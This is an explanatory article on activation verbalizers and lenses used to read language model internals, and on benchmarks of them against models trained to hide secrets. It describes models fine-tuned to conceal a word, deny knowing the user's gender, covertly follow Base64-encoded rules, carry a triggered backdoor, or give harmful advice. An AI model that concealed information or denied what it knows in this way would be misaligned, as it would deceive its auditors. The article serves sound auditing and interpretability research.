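# Verbalizing language model states that are close to a word and states that are not

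## What are activation verbalizers, and when is an internal state close to a word?

An activation verbalizer is a tool that takes numbers from inside a language model and produces text about what they represent. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. These lists can hold information that never reaches the model's output. For example, a model might represent that it is probably taking a safety test but not mention it in its output. Researchers who audit models want to find such information, and a verbalizer would put it into plain English.

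A verbalizer's description of an internal state is hard to check because nobody has a list of what a model's states mean. Researchers therefore train a secret into a model and test whether the verbalizer recovers it. Most of these planted secrets are single words or short facts, which makes scoring easy. For example, a Taboo model has learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. But language models take in and put out words and pieces of words, so a state that amounts to "gold" may be among the easiest to verbalize. A verbalizer that recovers such a word may still fail on a state that stands for a distance or a partly formed plan.

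So when is a state close to a word? The answer needs a little machinery.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives each token a position and works on all the positions through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers it holds at one layer and one position are an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

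$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h$ is the activation, the attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information already at this position. Since layers only add, the activation at layer 30 is the token's starting vector plus everything thirty layers have added to it, so a single activation combines many pieces of information.

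To make a prediction, the model multiplies its last activation by the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix and written $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is higher the further the activation extends along that token's row. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

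An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much research on model internals assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. On this view, the further the activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behavior toward the concept. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation in some settings, not a law, and they cite counterexamples such as features that span several interacting subspaces.

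Each row of $W_U$ gives a token its direction, but a model can have other directions too. For example, training may well leave a model with a direction for "this customer is about to lose patience", and no token's row has to point the same way.

Probes can find such directions without needing a word for a state like "about to defect". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations labelled by whether a property holds. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model with a hidden policy, which behaved harmlessly until a trigger appeared in its input. The probe's direction was the average difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous. It separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, where chance is 50%. But a probe detects only the property researchers chose beforehand,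 and a high score shows that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it.

### The logit lens

A lens needs no labels. It maps an activation to a ranked list of tokens, and the simplest one, the logit lens, does this by treating a middle layer as if it were the last:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

The logit lens takes an activation $h$ from any point in the model, applies the rescaling (norm) that the model applies just before its output, multiplies by the output matrix and takes the softmax. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The lens might show C entering the top twenty tokens at layer 6 and rising until it ranks first at the final layer.

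A state that puts one token near the top of such a list is a token-aligned state. It is "close to a word" in the sense that it lies close to that token's direction.

The definition depends on the lens. Middle layers may store information in different coordinates from the last layer, in which case multiplying their activations by $W_U$ gives a meaningless readout. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned adjustment at each layer, $W_U(W_\ell h + b_\ell)$, fitted so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), corrects for it by scoring each token by an activation's average effect on later outputs. A state can therefore look like noise under the logit lens but token-aligned under a better one, especially in earlier layers.

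Even with these corrections, a lens always outputs a list of scored tokens. If no single token expresses the content of a state, the lens can at best list related tokens.

### Patching an activation into a prompt

Early in 2024, two groups found similar ways around this. Language models are good at repeating and summarizing text, so both groups put an activation where the text would be and let the model generate a response of any length.

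*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the model on a source prompt and copies one activation, which it may then transform. It runs the same model, or a different one, on a second prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". At a chosen layer, it replaces the activation at the question mark with the copied one, then continues the computation. The pattern in the prompt makes the model likely to repeat whatever is now at the question mark. Other prompts can elicit other information. For example, putting the activation in place of x in "The largest city in x" should yield a city.

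Lenses are a special case of Patchscopes. Patching the activation $h$ straight into the last layer gives the output $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U f(h))$, where $f$ is whatever transformation was applied first. Leaving $h$ unchanged gives the logit lens, and a learned linear adjustment gives the tuned lens. A Patchscope can also use the layers in between, which lets the model describe the activation in sentences. These can show a progression across layers that would be hard to see in a ranked list of tokens. For example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched in activations of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open model. The first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom, layer 5 produced the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 produced Diana herself.

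However, those in-between layers do contain information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their method with a probe on twelve attributes of a subject. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, the Patchscope was right 47.8% of the time and the probe 5.0%, though the probe had little data to learn from, since half of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples. The company's activation may have contained the executive's name, or it may only have identified the company, and the rest of the model looked up the name after the patch. The paper claims only that the remaining computation can decode the information from the patched activation.

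Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, built nearly the same thing around a request to summarize a message, in which five copies of the activation stand in for the message. They also noticed a problem that every later verbalizer inherits. A language model that has written "Mount Everest" will happily carry on with "is a popular tourist attraction", whether or not the activation held anything about tourism. Their remedy is a relevancy score for each word of the output, the probability of that word with the activation in place minus its probability without it:

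$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{prompt, text so far, activation}) - P(\text{word}\mid\text{prompt, text so far})$$

A word that scores near zero comes from the text before it. To check the method, Chen and colleagues used it to choose between two possible states of an object in a text-based game. It recovered 60% to 80% of the information, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 samples. That is decent for a method with no training, but choosing between two given answers is very different from describing a state freely.

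The lack of training is also the weak point, because an activation taken from a late layer and inserted at an early one is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Barez and colleagues note that the decoding can distort or lose information in the activation.

### Training a model to answer questions

The natural fix is to train the decoder, the model that describes the activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built a training set of activations paired with questions and answers about them. To get activations with known content, they gave the target model instructions, such as to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply. Another language model wrote the instructions and the matching questions and answers. For this example, one question was how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer was with a note of self-assured victory. The decoder starts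 as a copy of the target model, receives activations from the target's layer 15 at its own layer 0, and learns to give the right answer. The training set had 16,732 points.

A verbalizer can do well on such data by reading the instruction from the activations at the instruction's own tokens. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues mask those activations in part of the data and supply only the ones from the later conversation, where the instruction still affects the activations but its words do not appear.

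Activation Oracles scale this up. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt that gives the layer number, then a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation, then any question in ordinary language. At layer 1 of the oracle they add each activation $v_i$ to whatever the model already holds at the matching placeholder, $h_i$, after scaling it to the same length:

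$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The scaling gives activations from different layers, and differences between two activations, a comparable size. The oracle can take one activation or a sequence of them.

The training mixture has about a million examples of three kinds. The first is the instruction questions from Pan and colleagues. The second is yes-or-no questions that Karvonen and colleagues made from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive. The third kind needs no labels. The oracle is given between 1 and 20 activations from a passage and must produce the 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. Any text can be used for this, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. Training an oracle that reads Qwen3-8B, a small open model, takes the equivalent of ten hours on one H100 chip, which is little compute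 by the standards of the field.

In all three kinds, the right answer is a fact about text: an instruction somebody wrote, a property of a review, or the neighboring words. This is because nobody can write a million correct answers about states they have no independent way of reading. But training an oracle on content that is already verbal invites text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the nearby text and answers from that. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raises a related worry in its summary of the work. If a model represents several clues that a user is Irish but has not drawn that conclusion, an oracle trained to guess demographics might draw it and report a belief the model never formed.

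### The natural language autoencoder

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a verbalizer without known correct answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A description is good if the reconstructor can recover the original activation from it.

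Both start from the target model. The verbalizer is a full copy. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains one special token, whose place the activation takes, and the description runs to a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map (with an offset) turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original. The pair trains to make the squared error between the two small:

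$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the description, AR is the reconstructor and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. Squared error is hard to interpret on its own, so the paper reports the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returns the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

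The verbalizer and reconstructor cannot start as plain copies of the target, because a verbalizer that has never received a middle-layer activation as input writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. The second stage no longer uses the summaries. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward the better the reconstructor recovers the activation from them, while the reconstructor keeps training on the same descriptions.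 This raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, the descriptions sometimes became garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the descriptions in English. The finished NLAs do seem to carry their information in the meaning of the words, since translating a description into French or shuffling its points lowers FVE only slightly. But the warm start trains them to begin with verbal descriptions, using summaries that are one model's guesses, from the text alone, about what another model might be attending to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

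The unexplained 0.2 to 0.4 of the variance could come from content that is hard to put into words, content the verbalizer could have described but didn't, or limits of the reconstructor. The FVE does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Two states of the same length

A toy model with a vocabulary of three words, *bread*, *cheese* and *tomato*, illustrates closeness. The words' directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal unit vectors, meaning arrows of length 1 at right angles to one another. State A is (4, 0, 0) and state B is (2.31, 2.31, 2.31). Both have length 4, so the toy model leaves out the norm step, which would treat them alike.

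The scores for A are 4, 0 and 0. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, *bread* gets 54.6 / 56.6, or about 96%. The three scores for B are equal, so each word gets about 33%. We can also apply two probes to the same states, one along A's direction and one along B's. The table also includes an empty state for comparison.

| State | Lens | Probe along A | Probe along B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 0, 0) | *bread* 96%, others 2% each | 4 | 2.31 |
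| B: (2.31, 2.31, 2.31) | 33% each | 2.31 | 4 |
| Empty: (0, 0, 0) | 33% each | 0 | 0 |

B is as specific as A, and a probe along B's direction reads B exactly as strongly as a probe along A's direction reads A. But the lens gives B the same readout as an empty state, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, and B's scores are all equal. A flat lens readout therefore doesn't show that the state is empty.

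B also has a good description: bread, cheese and tomato in equal parts. A larger vocabulary might have a token for this combination, "pizza". The full description gets a higher FVE than a partial one. If the mean activation is at the origin and the text mentions only bread, the best reconstruction along that direction is (2.31, 0, 0). The squared error is then about 10.7 out of 16, so the FVE is one third. If the text gives all three words in equal parts, the FVE is 1.

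A real model's vocabulary can have far more tokens than the model has dimensions. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 50,257 tokens and only 1,600 dimensions. The token directions therefore cannot all be at right angles, and one can typically write any activation as a sum of them in many different ways. So it means very little that a state can be built out of words, and the important question is whether a few words are enough.

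### Five ways to be far from a word

Here, a state is non-verbal if no single word or short phrase captures it, whether or not a longer description could. B is non-verbal in its own small vocabulary and takes six or seven words to describe. When a lens returns junk, it is easy to conclude that the state is impossible to describe, when it may only be hard to name in one word. The reason the word is missing also matters, because a verbalizer might handle one cause well and another badly.

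The simplest cause is that a word can be split into several tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", the response of living things to the length of the day, which a model may split this way. If the lens shows only "photo", the reader cannot tell whether the state concerns photoperiodism or photography. The concept has a name, but the lens can't show it in full if it takes more than one token. A method that generates free text can write the whole word.

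A ranked list of words cannot show how concepts are related. Suppose a state represents that the dog bit the man. A lens might correctly put *dog* and *man* at the top with 49% each, but its output would be the same if the man had bitten the dog. A sentence can state who bit whom, so a verbalizer that produces free text could express the relation, but only if it can extract the roles from the activation as well as the participants.

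Models are also known to represent quantities, and Gurnee and colleagues give the length of a line in characters as an example. Lengths vary smoothly or nearly smoothly, as do angles and positions on a map. Words like "short" and "long" divide such a range coarsely, but numerals can be more precise, and "about 42 characters" describes a single value well. A description of one value doesn't show how the values are arranged, for example that a model represents line lengths along a curve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations.

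Some content is spread across several activations. A model may hold part of a plan at one position and part at another, so that each activation supports only a fragment of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why an edit at a single token changed a model's planned rhyme only about half the time. For such content, the number of activations a tool can take at once matters more than the words it can produce. An Activation Oracle accepts a sequence of activations, while an NLA describes them one at a time, so its descriptions have to be combined afterwards.

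Finally, there may be no agreed name because people have never needed the concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they do not require it to have a natural human description. A model trained on a vast amount of text might track a useful regularity that fits no human category. One could still try to describe it at length, through examples of where it appears and what it does to the output, much as one explains an untranslatable word. Checking the description is harder because no answer key exists, and a confabulation, a specific claim that nothing in the activation supports, may look as good as an accurate description.

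Whether some states are impossible to describe in words is an open question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the worry speculative and offer one candidate, a model with a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that some trigger sets off. They suggest that such a model may be unable to put the trigger into words even where other techniques can detect it. But a trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and if a verbalizer misses one of these, the cause is not a lack of English words for it.

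## How are single-word secrets planted, and how well are they recovered?

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without saying it. Several groups have since tested verbalizers on these kinds of models, so much of the evidence on how well verbalizers recover secrets comes from models trained to conceal a common noun.

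### How a model comes to hold a secret word

Cywiński and colleagues drew 20 words from a list of 1,000 common English nouns, each a single token. For each word they fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the training conversations, which run for three to five turns. In each one the assistant gives hints, and the user either asks for another hint or guesses wrong. An automatic check confirmed that no conversation contained the secret word, so to produce good hints, the model has to infer what all the hints have in common.

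This is a convenient test because a guess either matches the word or doesn't, and because the model almost never says the word itself. Plain requests for the word never worked, and adversarial ones worked about 2% of the time. The activations probably contain the word, since a model that didn't represent it would struggle to give coherent hints about it.

The secret word is not hard to guess from the hints. A separate model given only the hints named it at least once in ten tries for 19 of the 20 Taboo models. The word can therefore be found without activations. The exercise tests whether a tool that uses activations gets the right answer.

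### What the logit lens and sparse autoencoders recovered

Cywiński and colleagues tried two such tools in their May 2025 paper. With the logit lens, they computed each token's probability from the activations at layer 32, averaged it over every position in the model's response, and discarded the tokens that the model had actually written. The remaining tokens with the highest averages were the guesses. The second tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of about 16,000. Many of these directions correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers took the directions that were most active over the response and used a lookup table to turn them into guesses.

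Each tool made one attempt per prompt on ten prompts for each of the 20 models, 200 attempts in all. Accuracy is the share of attempts that gave the right word. Pass@10 is the share of models for which at least one of the ten attempts was right. Majority@10 is the share of models for which the most frequent guess was right. In the "top five" rows, each attempt gives five words and counts as right if the correct word is among them.

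| Method | Pass@10 | Majority@10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| SAE, top word | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| SAE, top five | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Another model reading the hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |

Cywiński and colleagues treat Pass@10 as the main measure because an auditor can often check a short list of candidates. On that measure, the logit lens with five candidates per attempt succeeded for 15 of the 20 models. But ten attempts can produce up to 50 different words, so the list may not be short. With one guess on one prompt, the lens was right about one time in six.

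Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the logit lens may have done better than the SAE because it naturally suits single-token secrets, and that SAEs might adapt better to other kinds of secret. They call for tests with multi-token secrets, abstract concepts and hidden objectives. The worry that Taboo results depend on closeness to a word therefore dates from the introduction of the Taboo models.

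However, choosing a single-token secret does not guarantee that any given activation will lie close to that token. In the "smile" model, the lens gave "smile" a high probability only around layers 30 to 37, and the peaks often fell on predictable tokens such as "a" or "the". For five of the 20 models, the secret word never made the top five in any of the ten attempts.

### A gender and a hidden rule

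In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added two other kinds of secret, one of which is the user's gender. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions, on topics such as health guidelines, where a good answer depends on the user's gender. The answers always fit the same gender, and they used further examples to train the model to deny knowing it.

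The other secret is a hidden constraint on the model's output. The prompt contains an ordinary request plus an instruction in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. The model, a copy of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, learned to decode the instruction and follow it without revealing it. The instruction might be to reply in Polish, to use three sentences, or to write only in capitals.

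A smaller language model played the auditor. It received the output of some tool and guessed the secret, under different rules for each kind:

| Secret | Correct answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | one word, such as "gold" | one open guess |
| User's gender | "male" or "female" | one guess between the two |
| Hidden constraint | a rule of several words | best of five guesses, graded for similarity of meaning |

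Only the constraint is a rule. Gender is also a single word, but it is easier to guess because a random guess is right half the time.

Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than written descriptions of SAE features. Cywiński and colleagues explain that tokens are more direct evidence for discrete secrets like these, while the descriptions are broader and vary in quality. But tokens can also mislead. One tool compared activations with the model's input token vectors, and on the gender model it sometimes returned words for both genders, apparently because the state was close to both.

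The October work also gives two reasons to distrust a high recovery rate. In an earlier draft, the Taboo and gender models were trained only on examples about the secret. This left unusually strong traces in the activations, which made the Taboo word unrealistically easy to read from them. The final version mixes in ten times as much unrelated chat. Recovery also depends on the wording of the prompt. When a prompt demands the word directly, a Taboo model can refuse without using the word internally, which leaves little to read. On such prompts, nearly every technique failed on the Taboo models, including those that don't use activations.

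Cywiński and colleagues add that all three secrets come from a single round of fine-tuning, and that secrets which arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a model's activations.

### Activation Oracles on the same secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tried their Activation Oracles on all three secrets. They asked each model a direct question, such as "What gender do you have on file for me?", which the model deflected. Then they gave the oracle the model's activations and a plain question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?". The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, not from fine-tuned copies.

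The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that reads activations, which used the logit lens. On the hidden constraint, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method, also based on the logit lens, scored 52%. On gender, the oracle also beat the best such method, which used an SAE. However, methods that used only the model's text scored highest on one of the three tasks.

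The 59% and 21% figures don't show that rules are easier to verbalize than words, because the tests differ in other ways. The constraint is encoded in the prompt, and the model has to decode it to obey it. The Taboo word is only in the model's weights, and the model may not use it when refusing. The models also differ in size by a factor of about eight, and an answer with a similar meaning gets credit in the constraint test, while the Taboo test requires the exact word.

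The rules may also be close to words. The lens-based method scored 52% on the constraint even though a lens can only list tokens, probably because a rule such as "reply in Polish" has one word that reveals most of it. If the lens lists "Polish", the auditor can infer the rest. A rule without such a word, like agreeing with the user only when they sound unsure, would be a harder test, but Cywiński and colleagues describe no constraints of that kind.

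The scores also depend heavily on choices unrelated to the secret. Karvonen and colleagues trained a simpler oracle only on questions about instructions. On Taboo, it scored 4.4% when given the activations of the whole prompt and 21.6% when given only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. On gender, the same kind of oracle scored 91% with its best learning rate (a setting for how fast a model changes in training) and 65% with the next best. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't calculate these scores, so can't use them to make these choices. Training on the full mixture made the oracle less sensitive to the learning rate, which is one of the better arguments for using that mixture.

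### Natural language autoencoders on Taboo models

An NLA describes whatever activation it receives and takes no question, so nobody can tell it that there is a secret word to find.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the four publicly released NLAs to twelve Taboo models. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models, one to hide "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They then used the original model's NLA, without retraining it, to describe the activation at every position of every conversation. The descriptions contained the secret word at an average of 14% to 27% of positions across the three words, depending on the base model. Rates for single words ranged from 10%, for "ship" in Llama 3.3 70B, to 34%, for "snow" in Gemma 3 27B.

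The best part of the experiment is that, for any one base model, the user's message is identical whether the hidden word is "moon", "ship" or "snow", and it contains none of the three. On the tokens of that message, the NLA named the right word 12% to 25% of the time, and a word hidden in another model at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion could not produce three different answers from the same text. In one case, the NLA described the same token of the same prompt as part of a trivia quiz in all three models, but the quiz was about the moon in one, ships in another, and snow, ice and weather in the third.

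The word also appeared in descriptions of the user's message, before the model had written any hints. In Llama 3.3 70B, it appeared in descriptions of 21% of positions in the user's message, compared with 15% in the reply. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that the start of the assistant's turn is a good place to look.

A caveat from the October paper also applies here. Torrielli and colleagues followed the original Taboo recipe, which included no unrelated chat. If they kept it unchanged, their secrets may be easier to read than secrets planted in a model that also had a lot of other training.

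A related method describes only what fine-tuning changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a Taboo model and the base model it was fine-tuned from on the same neutral prompt, such as a request for a two-sentence joke. They gave the NLA the difference between the two models' activations at the same token. They tested 20 secret words in each of the same four base models. The NLA wrote four descriptions of each difference, and the result counted as a hit if at least one description contained the secret word.

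The method recovered the word for most of the 80 models. It worked best at tokens before the user's message, in the system prompt and the formatting around it. The activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so for a given model and position the NLA tended to recover the word either every time or never. Hit rates within the user's message were lower, mostly under 30%, but varied less across words.

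Hit rates alone would have been misleading for "book" and "song", because the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B wrote both words too often for models with other secrets. It wrote "book" in 40% of its descriptions for those models, so a high hit rate on the "book" model alone would have been weak evidence that it had recovered the secret. For most other words, the NLA named the secret far more often for the right model than for the rest.

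Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further, with a bonus for descriptions that contained the right word. The training set had six Taboo models and a larger number of word analogies. On seven Taboo models outside the training set, the average rate at which descriptions named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's gains were mostly on words that the NLA could already recover some of the time.

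### Probes, the logit lens and an oracle compared

These rates come from different models, prompts and scoring rules, so they are little evidence of whether a verbalizer needs the state to be token-aligned. It is more useful to compare several tools on the same models, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) did with copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. Cooperative copies gave hints, while strict copies mostly refused when someone tried to extract the word. The prompts ranged from requests for a hint to unrelated arithmetic.

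In every condition, probes identified a copy's secret word with over 98% accuracy, where chance was about 17%. The logit lens was less consistent. Bersia and Gaintseva applied it to the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The secret word ranked high when cooperative copies were giving hints, but sometimes ranked little better than chance when strict copies were refusing or answering an unrelated question. An oracle trained on the original model named the exact word up to 93% of the time for cooperative copies giving hints, and did less well on strict copies.

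Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that a concept can be linearly present in activations, meaning that a probe can find it, without being accessible through the model's vocabulary. That would be important here because even a common noun could then be in a state far from its own token. But as they point out, activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by recognizing the copy without detecting the word. The high accuracy on arithmetic questions, which have nothing to do with "leaf" or "moon", makes that explanation more plausible.

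The lens and the oracle both did best when cooperative copies were giving hints. This does not establish that the oracle depends on token alignment, because asking for a hint also makes the model use the word more and changes what it writes. For example, an oracle that reads the activations of a clue about something green on a tree might infer "leaf" from the clue itself.

### Does success on words carry over?

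Verbalizers can find an unspoken word. The same-text control by Torrielli and colleagues is strong evidence that verbalizers do more than paraphrase the visible text. This is useful to auditors, since a list of suspicious words is often a good place to start an investigation.

It is much less clear what these results imply for states that have no word. Recovery rates range from 4% to 93%, but the variation comes from the prompt, the position, the base model, the training data and the tool. The secret is nearly always a common noun with its own token. None of these studies compares such a noun with a secret that has no token of its own but that the model has learned and uses equally well, which is the comparison needed to measure how much the token helps. A verbalizer that could only pick up nouns might score about the same on a Taboo model as one that could describe anything.

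Taboo results may not overstate how well verbalizers work. The training teaches the model to avoid one English word, and Cywiński and colleagues found that some attacks on the model worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language. If the suppression reaches the layers that a verbalizer reads, a Taboo word could be harder to recover than an ordinary concept that the model is free to mention.

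Verbalizers have also been tested on tasks other than Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name and asked for facts such as the person's favorite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. This is evidence that oracles transfer to fine-tuned models whose new knowledge is absent from the text. However, the answers are words such as "pizza" and "mancala", so this is further evidence about recovering words.

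Experiments on hidden dispositions provide the better reply. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice, or encourage dangerous behavior in extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a harmless prompt and asked it, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent turned the answers into a hypothesis, and a grader scored it from 1 to 5. The oracle averaged about 2, as did the best existing method.

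No single word expresses a tendency to give reckless financial advice. The topic is the part of that disposition closest to a word, and a 2 on this scale requires only roughly the right topic, such as finance, without any mention that the advice is bad. Higher grades were mostly unattainable because half the training data was ordinary chat and five of the six models showed almost no misbehavior outside their topic.

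Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar test with the same three dispositions and got higher grades. Their baseline was an agent that could ask the models up to five questions but had no access to activations. They also included the Activation Difference Lens, an older method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering (adding a direction to the activations and observing what the model writes).

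| Disposition | Activation Difference Lens | Activation Oracle | NLA | Agent without activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The grade of 4.73 is the best evidence for the reply. An answer has to name the topic and clearly state that something about the training was unsafe to get a grade that high, so the oracle's answers must have conveyed more than "finance". On medical advice, though, the oracle did hardly better than the agent without activations. With three dispositions and such different results, it is too early to say that oracles read dispositions reliably. The Activation Difference Lens, which had the best average, is not a trained verbalizer.

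The NLA did worse on average because the agent mistook its repeated mentions of format for the main finding. Its descriptions typically opened with the genre and format of a text, as in "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and mentioned the topic only in passing. This problem matters for states that are not close to a word.

Training a verbalizer to name words may make it describe behavior less. Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted mentions of the secret word and of terms that suggest concealment, such as "hint", "reveal" and "secret word". After extra training that rewarded the right word, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the secret much more often, but its use of concealment terms fell by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 at one position. For Gemma 3 12B, the training did little to improve naming of the secret word, and concealment terms became more common.

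## How much of what a model represents is tied to words?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) tries to measure how much of what a model represents is close to some token. It finds that small sets of token directions account for no more than about a tenth of a typical activation, but that this tenth has a large effect on what the model says about its own state and on how it solves problems that take several steps. Success on Taboo models would be a good guide to how verbalizers do in general if most of what a model represents were close to some token.

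### How the J-lens works

The J-lens answers a what-if question. If an activation changed slightly, which tokens would the model become more likely to produce, now or later?

Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and add a small change $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last layer's activation, both at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift is proportional to it:

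$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries each give the rate at which one number in the last layer's activation changes with one number in the earlier activation. Multiplying the shift by the output matrix $W_U$ gives the change in every token's score.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changed how gradients are computed so that the Jacobian for a single prompt reproduces the model's prediction on that prompt almost exactly. But a single-prompt Jacobian mixes what an activation generally makes the model likely to say with effects specific to that prompt.

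A made-up example shows why averaging over prompts helps. Suppose that pushing an activation along a model's direction for France always raises the score of "France" by 1. It also raises "Paris" by 2 on a prompt about capitals, "French" by 2 on a prompt about languages, and "Europe" by 2 on a prompt about continents. On each prompt, the answer gains more than "France" does. Averaged over the three prompts, "France" gains 1 and each answer gains 0.67. With thirty prompts that each have a different answer, each answer would gain only 0.07 on average, while "France" would still gain 1.

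Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian, written $D_{t,t'}$ here, over all pairs of a position $t$ and the same or a later position $t'$. They also average over 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long, from text like the model's training data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\,[\,D_{t,t'}\,]$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. The readout replaces all the later layers with that matrix:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

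Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a token's J-lens vector, the direction that represents that token at layer $\ell$. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

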